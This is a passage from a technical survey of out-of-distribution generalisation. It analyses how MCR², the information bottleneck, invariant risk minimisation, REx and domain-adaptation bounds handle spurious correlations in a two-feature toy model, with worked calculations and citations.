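The head must be free to be nonlinear because, as Zhou and colleagues caution, a linear head may not separate the classes. One example is the earlier encoder that gives each animal its own line and uses the sign to record the background. It also scores exactly J*, but a linear head without a constant term gives opposite labels to z and −z, so it has to misclassify one input of each class. It makes the fewest errors on the source data by misclassifying the rare inputs. At δ = 0.01, its error is 1% in the source and 99% after reversal, the same as the S-encoder's. With a constant term, the head misclassifies only one mismatched input, and its error rises from 0.5% in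 the source to 49.5% after reversal.

Yu and colleagues evaluate their representations with a nearest-subspace classifier, which assigns a vector to the class whose subspace is closest. This classifier ignores the vector's sign, so it would get all four inputs right. The same exact optimum can therefore work with one standard classifier and fail almost completely with another.

The proposition also depends on the small number of inputs. Zhou and colleagues do not extend it to arbitrary input spaces or to labels that no feature determines.

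### The same test for the information bottleneck

Both encoders output one of two equally likely codes, and neither adds any randomness, so each retains I(X;Z) = 1 bit of the input. The C-encoder's bit is entirely about the label. For the S-encoder,

I(Z;Y) = 1 − h(δ),

where h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. At δ = 0.01, I(Z;Y) is about 0.919 bits. If each retained bit costs β, the C-encoder scores 1 − β and the S-encoder 0.919 − β. The charge for retained information is the same for both, so compression plays no part in the comparison. The difference of h(δ) comes entirely from the label term. Since h(δ) = h(1 − δ), a reversal leaves the S-encoder's score unchanged here too.

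No encoder can score higher than the C-encoder for any β between 0 and 1. A representation cannot carry more information about the label than it retains about the input, so the score is at most (1 − β) I(Z;Y). This is at most 1 − β, because the label contains only 1 bit. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) includes the general result that, when the input determines the label, a representation that retains all the information about the label and nothing else is optimal for every such β.

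The distinction between exact optima and near-optima also applies here. Without noise, the two encoders tie. As δ approaches zero, so does the S-encoder's shortfall h(δ), while its error after reversal approaches 100%. With noise in the sources, an exact optimum must contain the full bit about the label, so it never gives a cow and a camel the same code, and an unrestricted head is correct everywhere.

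For exact optima, the information bottleneck is slightly safer than MCR². The encoder that stores the background in the sign retains 1.08 bits at δ = 0.01, and the extra 0.08 bits lower its score. An optimal deterministic encoder maps each class to a single code, so a linear head with a constant term can separate the two classes.

In a richer model, compression can favour the environmental feature over the stable one. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) gives a counterexample in which the stable feature has six equally likely values, −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4, and its sign gives the label. The environmental feature has two values in each source environment and predicts the label perfectly there. Encoding the stable feature unchanged takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, while encoding the environmental feature takes 1 bit within each source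 environment. Compression therefore favours the environmental feature if the encoder can only weight and add the features, and after reversal every prediction is wrong. The paper uses this counterexample against a method that adds an invariance requirement to the information bottleneck. Here too, the target contains inputs that the sources lack. An encoder that could reduce the stable feature to its sign would also need only 1 bit, so the stable feature would no longer be at a disadvantage.

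One proposed remedy is to include the head in the objective. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) points out that mutual information does not depend on how the codes are arranged. It compares two networks with equal IB scores. A threshold at ½ separates the classes in the first network's output, but the second network's output needs a more complicated rule. The thresholded prediction carries 1 bit about the label for the first network and none for the second, so measuring the information in that prediction distinguishes the two.

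This remedy would not detect a reversal, because a prediction that is wrong 99% of the time carries as much information about the label as one that is right 99% of the time.

### Whether ordinary classification loss does better

Ordinary training has most of the same problems. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* splits the average classification loss (cross-entropy) into two parts:

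loss = H(Y|Z) + KL(P(Y|Z) ‖ q(Y|Z)).

The cross-entropy loss has two parts. The first is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the representation is known. The second is the average distance between the true label probabilities and the head's probabilities q, which is zero on the source data with the best possible head. With that head, the C-encoder has a loss of 0 and the S-encoder has a loss of h(δ), or 0.081 bits at δ = 0.01, the same as its shortfall under the information bottleneck. If we count errors instead of using cross-entropy, the shortfall is δ. For small δ, the S-encoder is therefore nearly optimal for ordinary training as well, but it fails just as badly after a reversal, so low source loss guarantees out-of-distribution generalisation no more than a high coding score does.

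Cross-entropy with the source head rises to about 6.58 bits on labelled data from the reversed environment, which reveals the failure. H(Y|Z) is still 0.081 bits, but the distance between the true and predicted probabilities rises from 0 to about 6.50 bits. The IB and MCR² scores of the representation stay the same, because neither formula contains the source head.

The difference can matter during training if the correlation reverses between source environments. Suppose two equally weighted sources have δ = 0.01 and δ = 0.99. The S-encoder's MCR² score is 0.1373 in each, so its average score is also 0.1373. But any single head fitted to this representation has an error of 50% over the two sources, so ordinary training on both would strongly favour C. Computing MCR² on the pooled data would also expose the problem, because S agrees with Y half the time in that data and the S-encoder scores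 zero. Zhou and colleagues distinguish averaging scores across sources from pooling the data and show that their near-optimum theorem holds for both, but in that theorem S usually agrees with the label in every source.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that many methods struggle to tell stable correlations from unstable ones. For MCR², their analysis adds an exact account of the score's symmetry, which persists even if the same linear coding operator has to be optimal in every source environment. A user of ordinary training can detect the failure by checking the loss on labelled data from a new environment, but someone who checks only the coding score will miss it, even with the labels.

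### Finite samples

Zhou and colleagues also tested their formulas in simulations, with 200,000 observations per environment and 50 random seeds for each setting. They fitted the head to source samples only and then kept it fixed. With a = 2 and a source mismatch probability of 0.01, raising the target's mismatch probability from 0.01 to 0.99 changed the S-encoder's average score from 0.13732 to 0.13725 and its average error from 0.995% to 98.995%. The C-encoder made no errors.

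The next test used three sources with mismatch probabilities of 0.00025, 0.0005 and 0.001, and a target with a mismatch probability of 0.999. The average gap from the optimum was 0.00039, as the formula predicts, and the average target error was 99.9%. Every sample contained all four inputs, so missing inputs cannot explain the failure.

Larger samples did not fix this failure. As the sample size rose from 1,000 to 1,000,000 per environment, the typical error in the estimated gap fell from 0.00028 to 0.00001, but the average target error stayed between 99.87% and 99.91%.

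A further difficulty with relying on exact optima is that the result showing they are safe applies to the full source distribution, and the best encoder on a finite sample may not be safe. At 1,000 observations per environment, the smallest sample size, none of the 50 runs contained all four inputs in every environment. At the next size, 21 runs did, and at the two largest sizes all 50 did. If a source sample contains no mismatched inputs, both encoders produce identical outputs on it and tie, as they do when δ is zero.

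The simulations confirm the formulas, but they do not show how often training would produce the S-encoder, because Zhou and colleagues specified the encoders in advance.

### What gradient descent selects

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests ordinary classification loss in a closely related model. It trains a linear classifier on a stable feature that always equals the label, an environmental feature ten times as large, and 298 coordinates of random noise. The environmental feature agrees with the label in 90% of training cases and 10% of test cases. After training on 1,000 examples, the classifier has 100% accuracy on the training data and less than 40% on the test data. Its training loss is of the order of 10⁻⁹, so incomplete optimisation does not explain the low test accuracy.

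Their explanation depends on each example's margin, which is the classifier's output multiplied by the correct label (+1 or −1) and is positive when the prediction is correct. When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent moves towards the solution with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The environmental feature is ten times as large as the stable one, so it needs only a tenth of the weight to produce the same margin. The environmental feature gives the wrong answer for about 100 training examples, but the classifier can fit those using their random noise. Puli and colleagues prove that this solution relies more on the environmental feature than on the stable one if the environmental feature is large enough and there are enough noise coordinates. The result can hold even when the classifier has fewer parameters than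 training examples.

The binary model has no noise coordinates, so an encoder cannot memorise mismatched examples in this way. The setting of Puli and colleagues is more realistic in this respect, because real images contain a lot of incidental detail.

They also propose loss functions that discourage very large margins, which do not require anyone to label the environmental feature. Predicting from the stable feature alone gives every example the same margin. In their linear model, with fewer coordinates than examples, any classifier with equal margins on all training examples uses only the stable feature. These loss functions reduced reliance on environmental features in several vision and language tasks.

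Which feature a network learns can also depend on how complicated the stable feature is and on the version of gradient descent. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network whose label depends on whether two binary features differ, so neither feature is informative alone. A simpler environmental feature competes with this pattern during training and eventually suppresses it. The environmental feature always dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch, favours the correct features, while computing each step from the whole training set favours misleading features that are easy to learn. The two papers use different models and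 definitions, so their results need not contradict each other, but they give no general rule about which feature a network will learn.

In the binary model, C and S have the same scale and complexity, so neither property would push training towards S. In photographs, the corresponding features may well differ in both. These three analyses concern standard classifiers, and their conclusions may not carry over to networks that maximise an IB or MCR² score.

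## Adding an invariance requirement across training environments

Suppose the background matches the animal in 99% of photographs from one country and 98% from another. Even this small difference is evidence that the relationship between background and label is not fixed. Pooling the photographs, or averaging a score over the two countries, discards that evidence. Invariance methods use it by requiring some part of the solution to be the same in every source environment, in the hope that it will also hold in new ones. Whether this helps depends on which part must stay the same.

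### From causal prediction to learned representations

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned the idea into a statistical method, invariant causal prediction. Its main assumption, as Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) explain in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, is that environments differ because of interventions on a system, but the process that produces the label from its direct causes stays the same. The method fits a separate regression in each environment and searches for a subset of the input variables that gives prediction errors with the same distribution in every environment.

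*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses a variant of the earlier regression example, in which the label is X₁ plus noise and X₂ is the label plus noise of variance 1. Here X₁ and the label noise both have a variance of 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Regressing the label on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Regressing it on X₁ and X₂ together gives coefficients of about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second, so the best fit depends on the environment.

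Minimising the largest source error instead of the average would not remove X₂. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a solution to that problem also solves, to first order, a weighted version of ordinary training. Here, such training gives X₂ a large weight.

Invariant causal prediction also has trouble with this example, because the errors of the regression on X₁ have variance 10 in one source and 20 in the other. It also needs input variables with meaningful causal relations among them, which pixels lack, and its search grows exponentially with the number of variables. Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns a representation instead of choosing among the given variables. It only requires that the average label for each value of the representation be the same in every source, so the amount of noise can vary.

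### The IRM and REx objectives

Let R_e(h) be the average loss of a predictor h in environment e, where the loss may be squared error, logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) or the error rate. IRM chooses an encoder f and a head g to minimise

Σ_e R_e(g∘f), subject to g ∈ argmin over g′ of R_e(g′∘f) for every source e.

The constraint requires that refitting the head to any one source would not improve its predictions on that source. For squared error and cross-entropy, this holds exactly when the expected label given f(X) = z is the same in all sources where z occurs. A constant representation satisfies the constraint whenever class frequencies are the same in every source, so the objective must also reward accurate prediction.

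This problem is hard to solve, because checking the constraint for one encoder means fitting a head in every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, lets a network φ output the prediction directly and treats the head as multiplication by the number w = 1. It minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(φ) + λ (dR_e(wφ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

If making all predictions slightly more or less confident would reduce the loss in some environment, the derivative there is not zero and the penalty is positive. The weight λ sets the balance between accuracy and invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues considered penalising the distance between the best heads in different environments, but this distance is discontinuous at exactly the representation they want. As the influence of X₂ on the representation shrinks towards zero, its coefficient in the refitted head keeps growing to compensate.

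Risk extrapolation (REx), by Krueger and co-workers, compares losses instead of heads. Its penalty is the variance of the losses across source environments, so it minimises the average loss plus

λ Var_e[R_e(h)].

A predictor that does well in one source and badly in another pays for the difference.

### The guarantee for linear regression

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for a linear model. The label is Y = γ·Z₁ + ε, where Z₁ contains the stable features and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. The input X has d coordinates and is a linear mixture of Z₁ and the environmental features Z₂. Some linear map can recover Z₁ from X. The distributions of Z₁, Z₂ and ε can all change between environments, and Z₂ may depend on ε.

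The representation is a matrix of rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent directions of the input. Suppose there are more than

d − r + d/r

source environments and that they are varied enough. Then a linear head that is optimal on this representation in every source is optimal in every other environment of the family as well. For d = 10, the theorem needs more than 19 sources if r = 1 and more than 7 if r = 5. Ahuja and colleagues restate the result with more than 2d sources, which is enough for any rank above zero, and add that the squared error of every IRM solution then never exceeds the largest noise variance in the family.

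Environments are "varied enough" if, for every non-zero vector x, the vectors E_e[XXᵀ]x − E_e[Xε], one for each environment e, span more than d − r dimensions. Two random halves of one dataset do not qualify, since they follow the same distribution. Splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable creates differences, but it can also destroy the invariance that the method is meant to find. The second-moment matrices that violate the condition form a set of measure zero, so having enough environments is usually the harder requirement to meet.

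The theorem does not require support overlap, because a straight line fitted in one region extends to all others. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to formulate a similar condition for nonlinear representations but could not prove that it usually holds. In their experiments, two training environments were often enough, far fewer than the theorem requires.

### One coding operator for every environment

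MCR² has no head to hold fixed across environments, so Zhou and colleagues substitute a linear coding operator, a 2×2 matrix D that changes the representation from f(x) to Df(x). Every Df(x) must have length 1. An encoder meets their requirement if a single D gives the highest possible coding score J_e(Df) in every source environment. The S-encoder, which records only the environmental feature of the two-feature model, always meets it (Theorem 4.1).

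The proof starts from the S-encoder's only two outputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which D maps to its columns, u and v. The columns must have length 1 but can form any angle θ. Let t = sin²θ, which is 0 when u and v lie on the same line and 1 when they are at right angles.

In an environment with mismatch probability δ, one class has second moment (1 − δ)uuᵀ + δvvᵀ, and the other has the same matrix with the two weights swapped. Both matrices have determinant δ(1 − δ)t, while their average has determinant t/4. As in the earlier calculation, det(I + aM) = 1 + a + a² det M, so the score is

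J_e(Df_S) = ½ log [ (1 + a + a²t/4) / (1 + a + a²δ(1 − δ)t) ].

This rises with t unless δ = ½, because ¼ − δ(1 − δ) = (δ − ½)² is otherwise positive. The best operators are therefore those with columns at right angles, including the identity matrix, which leaves the representation unchanged. At δ = ½, all operators score zero. The identity is optimal in every source, however much the mismatch probabilities differ. At a = 2 and δ = 0.01, the score is 0 at an angle of 0°, 0.074 at 45° and 0.137 at 90°. At δ = 0.02, the last two figures fall to 0.071 and 0.131, but the best angle is still 90°.

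The formula contains δ only in the product δ(1 − δ), so reversing the correlation leaves every operator's score unchanged, including the scores of non-optimal operators. Comparing operators by their coding scores therefore cannot distinguish an environment from its reversal.

The invariance requirement can exclude some encoders. If D could only rotate the representation, every encoder would meet the requirement, because rotations never affect a coding score. But D can also bring the two codes closer together or send both to the same vector. An encoder would therefore fail if different environments favoured incompatible operators, which does not happen with the S-encoder.

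The C-encoder with the identity operator reaches the highest possible score, J*, even under this constraint, so the earlier results about near-optima and exact optima still hold. In particular, the S-encoder can satisfy the shared-operator constraint exactly, come arbitrarily close to the constrained optimum and fail on almost every target input.

Zhou and colleagues checked the theorem on samples from three sources with mismatch probabilities of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 and a target with a mismatch probability of 0.99. They varied the angle between the columns in steps of 2°. The highest score came at 90° in every environment and every repetition, while the source head had a target error of about 99%. They conclude that this way of adding invariance to MCR² is insufficient, not that invariance is useless for it.

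### The same encoder under a prediction constraint

IRM requires a shared head instead of a shared operator, and the S-encoder can fail this requirement. When its output is (0, 1), the probability that Y = 1 is 1 − δ, so the best head under logistic loss outputs the logit log[(1 − δ)/δ]. With sources at δ = 0.01 and δ = 0.02, the best logits are about 4.60 and 3.89. No single head can output both for the same input, so an exact IRM constraint under logistic loss rules out the S-encoder.

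If the loss is the error rate, only the more likely label matters. Predicting that Y equals S is then the best rule in both sources, so the S-encoder satisfies the constraint. The table extends the comparison to other pairs of sources.

| Source values of δ | One operator optimal in both? | One head optimal in both, by error rate? | One head optimal in both, by logistic loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
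| 0.01 and 0.02 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | Yes | No | No |

Two sources with the same δ provide no evidence that S is unstable, and none of the constraints excludes S. The C-encoder satisfies every constraint in each row, although under logistic loss its head approaches the optimum only as its logits grow without limit.

Ahuja and colleagues use the same two-feature model to show how little the constraint achieves when the loss is the error rate. One rule gives C a weight of 1 and S a weight of ½, and predicts Y = 1 when the total is at least ¾. It classifies all four inputs correctly, so it satisfies the constraint for any number of sources, even infinitely many. But if S could equal 2 in the target, the rule would misclassify the input with C = 0 and S = 2.

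The exact logistic constraint is stronger, but practical methods replace it with a penalty. For the S-encoder with a head fitted to both sources together, the REx penalty and the average IRMv1 penalty per environment, before the weight λ, work out to the same quantity,

ℓ² × (variance of δ across sources), with ℓ = log[(1 − δ̄)/δ̄],

where δ̄ is the average mismatch probability. For sources at 0.01 and 0.02, this is about 0.0004, while the average loss is 0.078. A weight of λ = 100 turns the penalty into 0.044, which is noticeable. For sources at 0.0001 and 0.0002, the loss is 0.0015 and the penalty, at the same weight, only 0.00002. As the background becomes more reliable in the sources, the S-encoder thus comes arbitrarily close to the optimum of both penalised objectives at any fixed λ, and its error after reversal approaches 100%. The exact constraint separates the two encoders whenever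 the sources differ in δ, but a small value of the penalised objective does not.

### Too few environments, and nonlinear features

Rosenfeld and colleagues studied IRM in a classification model with many features, assuming unlimited data from each training environment. Given the label, the stable and environmental features are Gaussian, with opposite means for the two classes. Only the environmental features' means and variances depend on the environment. When the input is a linear function of all these features, the best IRM solution uses only the stable ones if and only if there are more training environments than environmental features, apart from degenerate cases.

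For example, suppose two environmental features have variance 1, and their means for the positive class are (3, 1) in one source and (1, 3) in the other. Each feature is unstable on its own, but their sum has a mean of 4 in both sources, so the same head is optimal for the sum in both. That head has a source error of about 0.2%. If the lowest error possible with the stable features alone is 2.3%, the environmental predictor meets the invariance constraint and is more accurate on the sources. In a target with means of (−3, −1), it is wrong 99.8% of the time. Adding a third source with means of (2, 1) would make this predictor violate the constraint, because the sum would have a mean of 3 there.

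More environmental features create more such combinations to exclude, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect image data to have far more environmental dimensions than there are sources. They also criticise the original linear guarantee because it depends on the rank of the representation, and the IRM objective does not ensure a suitable rank.

For nonlinear representations, they prove a worse result by constructing an encoder that outputs only the stable features near the source means of the environmental features, and outputs the environmental features as well everywhere else. Almost all source data lie in the region near those means, so the encoder looks invariant on them and its IRM penalty is tiny. With 100 environmental dimensions of variance 1 and one choice of region size, fewer than 4 in a million source examples fall outside the region. If a target's means are far enough from those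 of every source, almost all of its data fall outside, and the predictor matches ERM on nearly every input. Its error can exceed 97% when the correlations between the environmental features and the label reverse strongly enough. Similar results hold for REx and other variants.

Kamath and colleagues reply in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that this construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the encoder can memorise where the source data lie. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that IRM should have little advantage over ERM when the sources approximately cover the space of possible environments. But sources can share all their inputs with the target without covering the range of correlations, and exact IRM can then have a clear advantage.

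Kamath and colleagues give an example with two binary features, one stable and one environmental. The stable feature disagrees with the label 25% of the time. The environmental feature disagrees with it 10% and 20% of the time in the two source environments, and 90% of the time in the target. ERM predicts from the environmental feature and is wrong on 90% of target cases, while exact IRM uses the stable feature and keeps its error at 25%.

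### Failures of the practical penalty

The same paper shows that IRMv1 can lose this advantage. Arjovsky and colleagues had left open whether a linear head would admit some non-invariant predictors, and it does. The full constraint compares the expected label at every value of the representation, whereas the linear version imposes only one equation per environment. Every predictor that satisfies the full constraint also satisfies the linear version, but some predictors satisfy only the linear version.

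In the failing example, the stable feature disagrees with the label 10% of the time, while the environmental feature disagrees with it 20% of the time in one source and 25% in the other. Exact IRM has a loss (half the squared error) of 0.18 in both sources and in a target where the environmental feature disagrees 90% of the time. ERM's loss is slightly lower in the sources, at 0.15 and 0.16, but higher in the target, at about 0.3. The linear version of IRM relies on the environmental feature even more than ERM does and has a target loss of 0.38. This problem can persist even with infinitely many sources.

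Even if two environments have identical label probabilities, finite samples from them will show slightly different ones, so a truly invariant representation can violate the exact constraint on the samples. Kamath and colleagues call IRM extremely fragile to such differences. They also point out that an invariant predictor can have different losses in different environments, so IRM, which picks the invariant predictor with the lowest source loss, may pick one that generalises worse than another.

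IRMv1 has nonetheless worked on at least one image task. In Colored MNIST, a network must tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with 25% of the labels flipped at random. Colour disagrees with the label in 10% of images in one source environment, 20% in the other, and 90% in the target environment. Arjovsky and colleagues report target accuracies of 17.1% for ERM and 66.9% for IRMv1. The best possible classifier based on the digit alone would reach 75%. But Ahuja and colleagues report that IRM did no better than ERM on a version without the flipped labels, in which the digit determines the label, as C does in the two-feature model.

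Several papers change the objective or the optimisation. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) treats the environments as players in a game and looks for an equilibrium. Its accuracy was similar to or better than that of the original method, with much less variation between runs. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, Lai and Wang (2024) interpret the IRM penalty as a measure of how much the loss varies with the head. They propose a version based on absolute instead of squared changes, which has its own requirements for out-of-distribution generalisation.

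*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes another objective, MRI-v1, and shows that the choice of optimiser can matter a lot. On one version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a target loss of 0.69 with one optimisation method and 0.47 with another. A classifier that always gives both labels a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 (log 2). MRI-v1 reached 0.29 with the better method, close to the 0.24 of the model listed as an oracle. These are improvements on particular tasks, and varied sources are still needed.

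### Telling a geometric constraint from a predictive one

A user can test whether an invariance constraint concerns the geometry of the representation or its relationship to the label by swapping the two class names in one source environment, without changing the inputs or the encoder. The constraint concerns the relationship to the label if the swap can break it; otherwise, it concerns the geometry.

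The shared coding operator is of the geometric kind, because its formula sums over classes regardless of their names. IRM is of the predictive kind, because the best head for the swapped environment gives the opposite answers. The swap also affects REx, because a fixed head with 1% error in that environment would have 99% error after the swap.

A formula can contain labels and still be unaffected by swapping the class names. This is true of MCR², which needs labels to form its class averages, and of a rule that I(Z;Y) must be equal in all sources. Some methods require the distribution of the representation, ignoring labels, to be the same in every environment. The S-encoder also satisfies this requirement, since its two codes are equally common for every δ. In the regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the requirement would exclude even the stable feature X₁, because its variance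 differs between the sources.

A constraint may respond to a drastic change, such as swapping the names, and still miss smaller ones. For example, IRM with the error rate detects a move from δ = 0.01 to 0.99 but not from 0.01 to 0.02. It is therefore worth repeating the test with a shift of the size found in the sources, and checking whether the constraint holds exactly or only enters the objective as a penalty with a fixed weight.

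## Bounding the target error by the size of the shift

Invariance methods use the differences between source environments to predict what will stay the same in a target. One can instead assume a limit on how much the target differs from the source and calculate how far the error can then rise. The calculation is often short, but it is harder to know whether the limit is small for a learned representation.

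### When each class keeps its distribution

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Let TV_y be the distance between the source and target distributions of the representation Z within class y. If these distances are small, the representation has class-conditional stability.

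Suppose that each class has the same frequency p_y in the source and the target. Fix a head g, and let A_y be the set of codes to which g gives a label other than y. The head misclassifies an example of class y exactly when its code falls in A_y, so its error in environment e is

L_e = Σ_y p_y P_e(Z ∈ A_y | Y = y).

The sets A_y stay the same because the head does, and the probability of A_y within class y can change by at most TV_y. Subtracting the source error from the target error therefore gives

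|L_T − L_S| ≤ Σ_y p_y TV_y.

This holds for any number of classes and any head, linear or not, and it doesn't require support overlap.

In the two-feature model, the S-encoder records only the environmental feature, which disagrees with the label with probability δ. Within each class, its two codes have probabilities 1 − δ and δ, so the distance between two environments is the change in δ. If δ rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the distance is 0.04 and the bound on the error is 5%. If the correlation reverses and δ rises from 0.01 to 0.99, the distance is 0.98 and the bound is 99%. In both cases, the head's actual error equals the bound. For the C-encoder, which records only the stable feature, the distance is always zero.

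The bound can also be far too pessimistic. An encoder that records both features has a distance of 0.98 under the reversal, but a head that uses only the stable feature still makes no mistakes.

An IB or MCR² objective can help lower the source error L_S, but it does not directly constrain TV_y because neither formula includes the target distribution. Compression can affect this distance indirectly, since encoding an input can reduce it but never increase it. Discarding either feature compresses the two-feature input to one bit, but under reversal, discarding S reduces the distance from 0.98 to 0, while discarding C leaves it at 0.98.

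Class frequencies often change as well. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, prove that for k classes

|L_T − L_S| ≤ (Σ_y |p_y^S − p_y^T|) × W + 2(k − 1)Δ.

W is the highest error rate of any class in the source, and Δ is the largest change from source to target in the probability of any one confusion, such as predicting "camel" for a cow. Exact class-conditional stability, called generalized label shift, makes Δ zero. The source and target errors then add up to at most 2W.

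The error on the worst class matters even when the shift changes only how common each class is. Suppose 1% of patients at the source hospital have a disease, and a classifier misses half of them but misclassifies only 0.1% of healthy patients. Its source error is 0.6%. At a clinic where half the patients have the disease, its error is 25%. IB and MCR² both weight each class by its source frequency, so the error rate of a rare class has little effect on either objective.

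Tachet des Combes and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If a classifier has low error in both environments, and the overall distributions of Z match after correcting for class frequencies, the distribution of Z within each class cannot have changed much. For the S-encoder with errors of 1% and 5%, their result gives an upper bound of 0.12 on TV_y, whose true value is 0.04.

### A cap on the density ratio

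Suppose no combination of input and label is more than B times as probable in the target as in the source. Adding up the probabilities of the combinations that a predictor h gets wrong gives

L_T(h) ≤ B × L_S(h).

When δ rises from 0.01 to 0.05, mismatched inputs become five times as common and matched inputs slightly rarer. So B is 5, and the bound for the S-encoder's head is 5 × 1% = 5%. Under reversal, B is 99 and the bound is 99%. The density-ratio and total variation bounds give the same values here but differ in other cases.

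If the source error is zero, the density-ratio bound on the target error is also zero for any finite B. This is correct for the encoder that records both features, for which the total variation bound was too high. But if the target consists of 98% ordinary source cases and 2% cases that never occur in the source, B is infinite, whereas the total variation bound adds at most 2 percentage points to the source error.

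The ratio for representations has to include the label. The S-encoder's two codes are equally common in every environment, so the ratio for the codes alone is 1, but under the reversal the ratio for pairs of code and label is 99.

The S-encoder was a counterexample to a guarantee based on a near-optimal coding score because B had no cap. In the theorem of Zhou and colleagues, the score approaches its optimum as δ approaches zero. The source error falls, but the reversal ratio (1 − δ)/δ grows just as fast, so their product stays close to 1. Fixing B in advance prevents this. With a = 2, an S-encoder that usually agrees with the label and scores within 0.001 of the optimum must have a δ of at most about 0.0015. If B is 10, its target error is at most 1.5%.

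In this calculation, the coding score limits the source error, and the assumption about B limits how much that error can grow. The objective does not guarantee that assumption. The calculation covers only the S-encoder, so other near-optimal encoders would need their own proof, which would also have to specify what kind of head the user fits.

### Divergence and joint error

The user may have labelled source data and unlabelled target data, a setting known as unsupervised domain adaptation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter trained on existing users' email and then adapted to a new user who has not yet marked any messages. For a class H of two-label predictors, they prove that every h in H satisfies

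L_T(h) ≤ L_S(h) + ½d + λ.

The term ½d is the largest difference between the two environments in how often any two predictors in H disagree. The joint error λ is the smallest value of L_S(h) + L_T(h) over all predictors h in H.

The proof compares h with the predictor h* that attains λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the source by at most ½d, and the source rate is at most L_S(h) + L_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

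The bound is attractive because d can be estimated from unlabelled data by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. For a class H of limited complexity, the estimate converges as the samples grow, whereas total variation cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Estimating λ, however, requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues regard small λ as the most relevant case for adaptation, and point out that if λ is large, no predictor does well in both environments.

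Whether λ is small depends on the encoder. The table applies the bound to the reversal from δ = 0.01 to 0.99. H contains every possible rule for the available information. The first two rows evaluate the rule that predicts Y = S, and the third evaluates the rule that predicts Y = C.

| Information available | Source error | ½d | λ | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.99 |
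| S only | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 1.01 |
| C only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both features are available, unlabelled data can reveal the shift through the divergence. Once the encoder discards C, the divergence falls to zero, and the source and target errors of each of the four possible heads add up to 1. The problem now lies in this combined error, which unlabelled data cannot reveal.

*Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives the general reason for this trade-off: the divergence d is a maximum over classifiers, whereas the joint error λ is a minimum. If an encoder discards information, fewer distinct predictors remain, so d can only fall and λ can only rise. An IB penalty may therefore reduce d while increasing λ. IB and MCR² directly address only one of the three terms, the source error.

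### Matching the overall distributions

Many adaptation methods try to make d small by training the encoder so that source and target representations have the same overall distribution. A common approach is to train a second network to tell them apart, and to train the encoder to increase that network's error. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that the target error can still be high when the two distributions match and the source error is low.

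In their example, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. A rule that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½ is correct in both environments. An encoder that adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones spreads both sets of representations evenly between 0 and 1. The two distributions match exactly, but label 1 is in the upper half for the source and in the lower half for the target. At each point, any head is therefore right in one environment and wrong in the other, so its source and target errors add up to 1, and lowering the source error raises the target error by the same amount.

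The two classes are equally common in this example, so the failure comes entirely from the change within classes. A difference in class frequencies causes a separate problem. Suppose half of the source patients have a disease but only 10% of the target patients do. If the representations match exactly, a fixed head predicts disease equally often in both groups. That rate cannot equal both 50% and 10%, so the head's error rates on the two groups must add up to at least 40 percentage points.

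Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound for two classes that also covers imperfect matching, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues extend it to any number of classes. If the class frequencies differ at least as much as the representation distributions do, then

L_S + L_T ≥ ½ (√JS_Y − √JS_Z)².

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. JS_Y compares the class frequencies and JS_Z compares the representations. For the hospital example with perfect matching, the lower bound is about 7 percentage points with JS in bits, much less than the 40 from the direct argument. Matching the representations more closely reduces JS_Z and raises the lower bound.

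Zhao and colleagues also give an upper bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the source and target label probabilities at each input or code. For the S-encoder under reversal, this difference is 0.98, so the bound is 0.01 + 0 + 0.98 = 0.99. This equals the actual target error and is slightly tighter than the 1.01 in the table. Adding a distribution-matching penalty to IB or MCR² would constrain the divergence but not this difference.

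### Information loss and latent error

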